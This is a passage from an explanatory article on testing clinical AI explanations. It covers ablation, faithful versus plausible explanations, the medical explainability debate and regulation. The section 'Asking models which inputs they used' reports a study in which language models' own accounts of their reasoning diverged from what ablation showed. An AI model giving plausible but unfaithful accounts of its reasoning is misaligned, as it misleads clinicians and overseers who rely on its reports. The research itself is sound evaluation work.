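Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game happens to use an operation that the others don't. The result would probably not generalise to a fourth game. Lesion results are even harder to interpret in real brains, because other regions can take over from damaged ones.

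The comparison applies most directly to ASDchat, where the researchers removed a component. The lower AUC shows that the complete system needs the evidence branch to perform as well as it does, just as *Donkey Kong* needs certain transistors. But a component's name and the effect of removing it don't establish what it computes. Removing an input stream is more like unplugging the joystick. It is a cleaner experiment because it leaves the model intact, but it shows even less about what happens inside the model.

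Jonas and Kording suggest that their experiment would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating one mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Researchers can test a clinical model in a similar way. Predicting depression from an interview involves many operations at once, but using recordings that differ only in pause length would isolate one of them.

### What dependence is good for

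Ablation still provides causal evidence. When a researcher changes an input, holds everything else constant and sees the output change, the change in the input caused it. Attention weights and a model's written account of its reasons don't provide such evidence, because both can look the same whether or not changing the input would change the output.

For many decisions, an ablation result is enough, even if nobody understands how the model reasons. A hospital whose software would fill missing procedure records with zeros can plan around the drop in recall that Guo reported, and a clinic choosing between sensors can rely on retraining results.

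Ablation results can also count against a claim about a model's reasoning. In the SIGMA study, shuffling the audio changed none of the predicted scores, so on those patients the model can't have been reasoning from tone of voice in any way that affected its answers. Guo's result for vital signs also counts against the claim about clinicians, but less conclusively, because a larger combination of streams might have made up for them. An accurate description of a model's reasoning has to be consistent with its ablation results, but many incorrect descriptions will be too.

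### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations that people often confuse. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to decide how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

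Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would perform better with this system because they would trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. They therefore advise against using human judgements, correct labels or users' performance to measure faithfulness.

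By this standard, agreement with clinical expectations is evidence that Guo's description is plausible, but it adds little evidence that the description is faithful. If vital signs had ranked first and procedures last, it would have been easy to write an equally convincing description of the model as reasoning like a nurse who watches the monitors.

Faithfulness is difficult to test. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rely on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Models A and B are a counterexample on the clinic's data, because they make the same predictions for all 100 patients but follow different rules. Another assumption is that each part of the input contributes independently, so erasing the parts that an explanation marks as important should change the prediction.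 This assumption fails when one stream can substitute for another.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. They think it is unproductive to keep proving that explanations aren't perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies the model. For a clinical model, researchers could report that the explanation "the model needs both signs" correctly predicts the model's output for 95% of patients, and describe the other 5%.

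### The dispute over explanations in medicine

Doctors and AI researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, for individual patients, current explainability methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias. They recommend thorough internal and external validation, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

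Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that after-the-fact explanations only approximate what a model does, but still consider them useful. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw heatmaps along with the model's predictions. The radiologists were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also defend explainable AI while granting that some of the concerns about it are valid.

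If the radiology result holds up in other settings, it is a good reason to show heatmaps to radiologists. It isn't evidence that the heatmaps are faithful, as the punctuation example shows. The experiment on predicting outputs is more relevant, because someone who can predict how a model will respond to a change knows something true about its behaviour.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics apply a double standard, because patients rely on doctors' explanations even though these often don't match the process that led to the judgement. This is a fair point about what patients should expect from a consultation, but a weaker reason to relax the standard for research papers. A researcher can remove what the patient said from a model's input and repeat the prediction in minutes, which nobody can do with a doctor's memory. It is therefore reasonable to judge a paper that claims to describe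 a model's reasoning by the tests available.

### Asking models which inputs they used

Language models can give an account of their reasoning when asked, and ablation can check part of that account. Javadov and colleagues, whose questions about missing inputs were described earlier, also asked ten models about inputs they had received. In one task, each model assigned genres to a film from its poster and plot summary, then stated what it would have answered from each one alone. The researchers then ran the model on each input separately and compared its actual answers with the ones it had stated. The results are percentages of answers, pooled over all ten models.

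| Which input alone gives the same answer | According to the model | When tested |
|---|---|---|
| Only the plot summary | 48.8 | 25.5 |
| Only the poster | 8.3 | 16.9 |
| Either one | 28.6 | 19.6 |
| Neither | 14.3 | 38.0 |

The models' accounts understated how often the answer depended on both inputs together. A clinical system with the same tendency would attribute a diagnosis to the transcript alone when it also depended on the scan.

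A smaller experiment used 55 questions about driving scenes filmed by six cameras. Human annotators had recorded which camera showed the evidence for each answer, and the researchers split the cameras into two sets of three. When a model's account singled out one set, that set contained the evidence in 97.3% of cases, compared with 86.9% when the ablation singled out one set.

This may show that a model's account can be plausible without being faithful. The account can correctly identify where the evidence is while the model's answer depends on something else. In a clinic, a report that named the right symptom could likewise be convincing even if the model's answer did not depend on that symptom.

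Asking for an account also lowered task scores across the open-weight models by a median of 3.6 percentage points, so a model doesn't behave identically with and without the request. None of the tasks was medical, though *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* applies the same kind of check to reports about a separate clinical model. Javadov and colleagues caution that agreement between an account and an ablation "says what the model does, not how it computes".

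### Stronger evidence about reasoning

To learn more than whether the output depends on a stream, a researcher can start by changing smaller parts of the input. For ASDchat, the researcher could replace the frames around 120 seconds, where the written evidence places the child's failure to respond, with frames from elsewhere in the recording. If that behaviour influences the decision, the predicted probability of autism should fall more than it does when randomly chosen frames are replaced. The test would also show how far the listed times can be trusted, which is uncertain because the evidence branch scored only 52.9% for placing behaviours at the right time on 100 held-out recordings.

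The evidence branch also needs a control. Chen and colleagues could train the complete system with the behavioural descriptions randomly reassigned among the children. If the AUC stayed near 0.953, the extra network would explain the gain. If the AUC fell to about 0.888, the content of the descriptions would be a much better explanation.

Some changes are difficult to make in a recording. Lengthening a patient's pauses, for example, also alters the rhythm and duration of the interview. In that case the researcher can intervene on the model's internal representations:

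1. Find a pattern of internal values that tracks pause length across many patients.
2. Record this pattern for a patient with long pauses.
3. Run the model on a patient with short pauses, but replace that pattern with the recorded one.
4. Compare the change in predicted risk with the change that the proposed rule implies.
5. Repeat the procedure with other internal patterns of similar size, as a control.

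This can distinguish between rules that ordinary ablation can't. Suppose v in the earlier example stands for long pauses instead of a flat voice. Inserting the pattern for long pauses should then raise model A's predicted risk only for patients who make hopeless statements, and model B's only for patients who don't.

A network can represent pause length without using it, so finding the pattern is not enough. The replacement step tests whether the network uses it, but the pattern may also track something related, such as age, and the combination of old and new values may never occur in real patients. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the change. And a model can be sensitive to a pattern that explains little of its accuracy, as with the background noise in Kopar and colleagues' experiment.

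Even a well-tested rule describes only the model. To claim that the model reasons as clinicians do, the researcher also has to study clinicians, preferably on patients for whom different rules lead to different answers, because almost any competent model will give the same answer as a doctor on easy cases.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Each of these sentences could appear in a paper about the clinic's depression screen:

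| Wording | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "The voice recordings contain information about depression." | A voice-only model that beats both guessing and models of suspected confounds on new patients |
| "A model built without the voice performs almost as well." | Retraining without the voice, with a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude an important loss |
| "This model relies on the voice." | A change in the finished model's output when the voice is shuffled or masked, alone and together with other streams |
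| "The voice raised this patient's predicted risk." | The same patient's prediction with other plausible voice data, and a statement of what the comparison was |
| "The model responds to long pauses." | Changes to the pauses alone, in the recording or in the model's internal representation, with controls |
| "The model flags patients only if they have both signs." | Correct forecasts of its output for patients with one sign, and after internal replacements |
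| "The model reasons as clinicians do." | A tested rule for the model, and a comparison with clinicians on the same patients, including difficult cases and mistakes |

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, does not require an ablation or a test of whether an explanation is faithful. Its 27 items include reporting performance with confidence intervals and explaining how users should handle poor or unavailable input data. An ablation that imitates a sensor failure would help with the second of these. The guideline's emphasis on performance is in line with the earlier recommendation by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who all helped write it.

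Regulators ask for transparency in more general terms. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its British and Canadian counterparts published non-binding principles that encourage manufacturers to communicate a model's logic when it is available, but don't specify how to establish that logic. The EU AI Act, as adopted the same year, goes further for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Users must be able to interpret the output, and the technical documentation must describe the system's general logic and the relevance of its different parameters. A manufacturer could include an ablation table in that documentation, but the Act doesn't require one, or any experiments on the model's internal representations.
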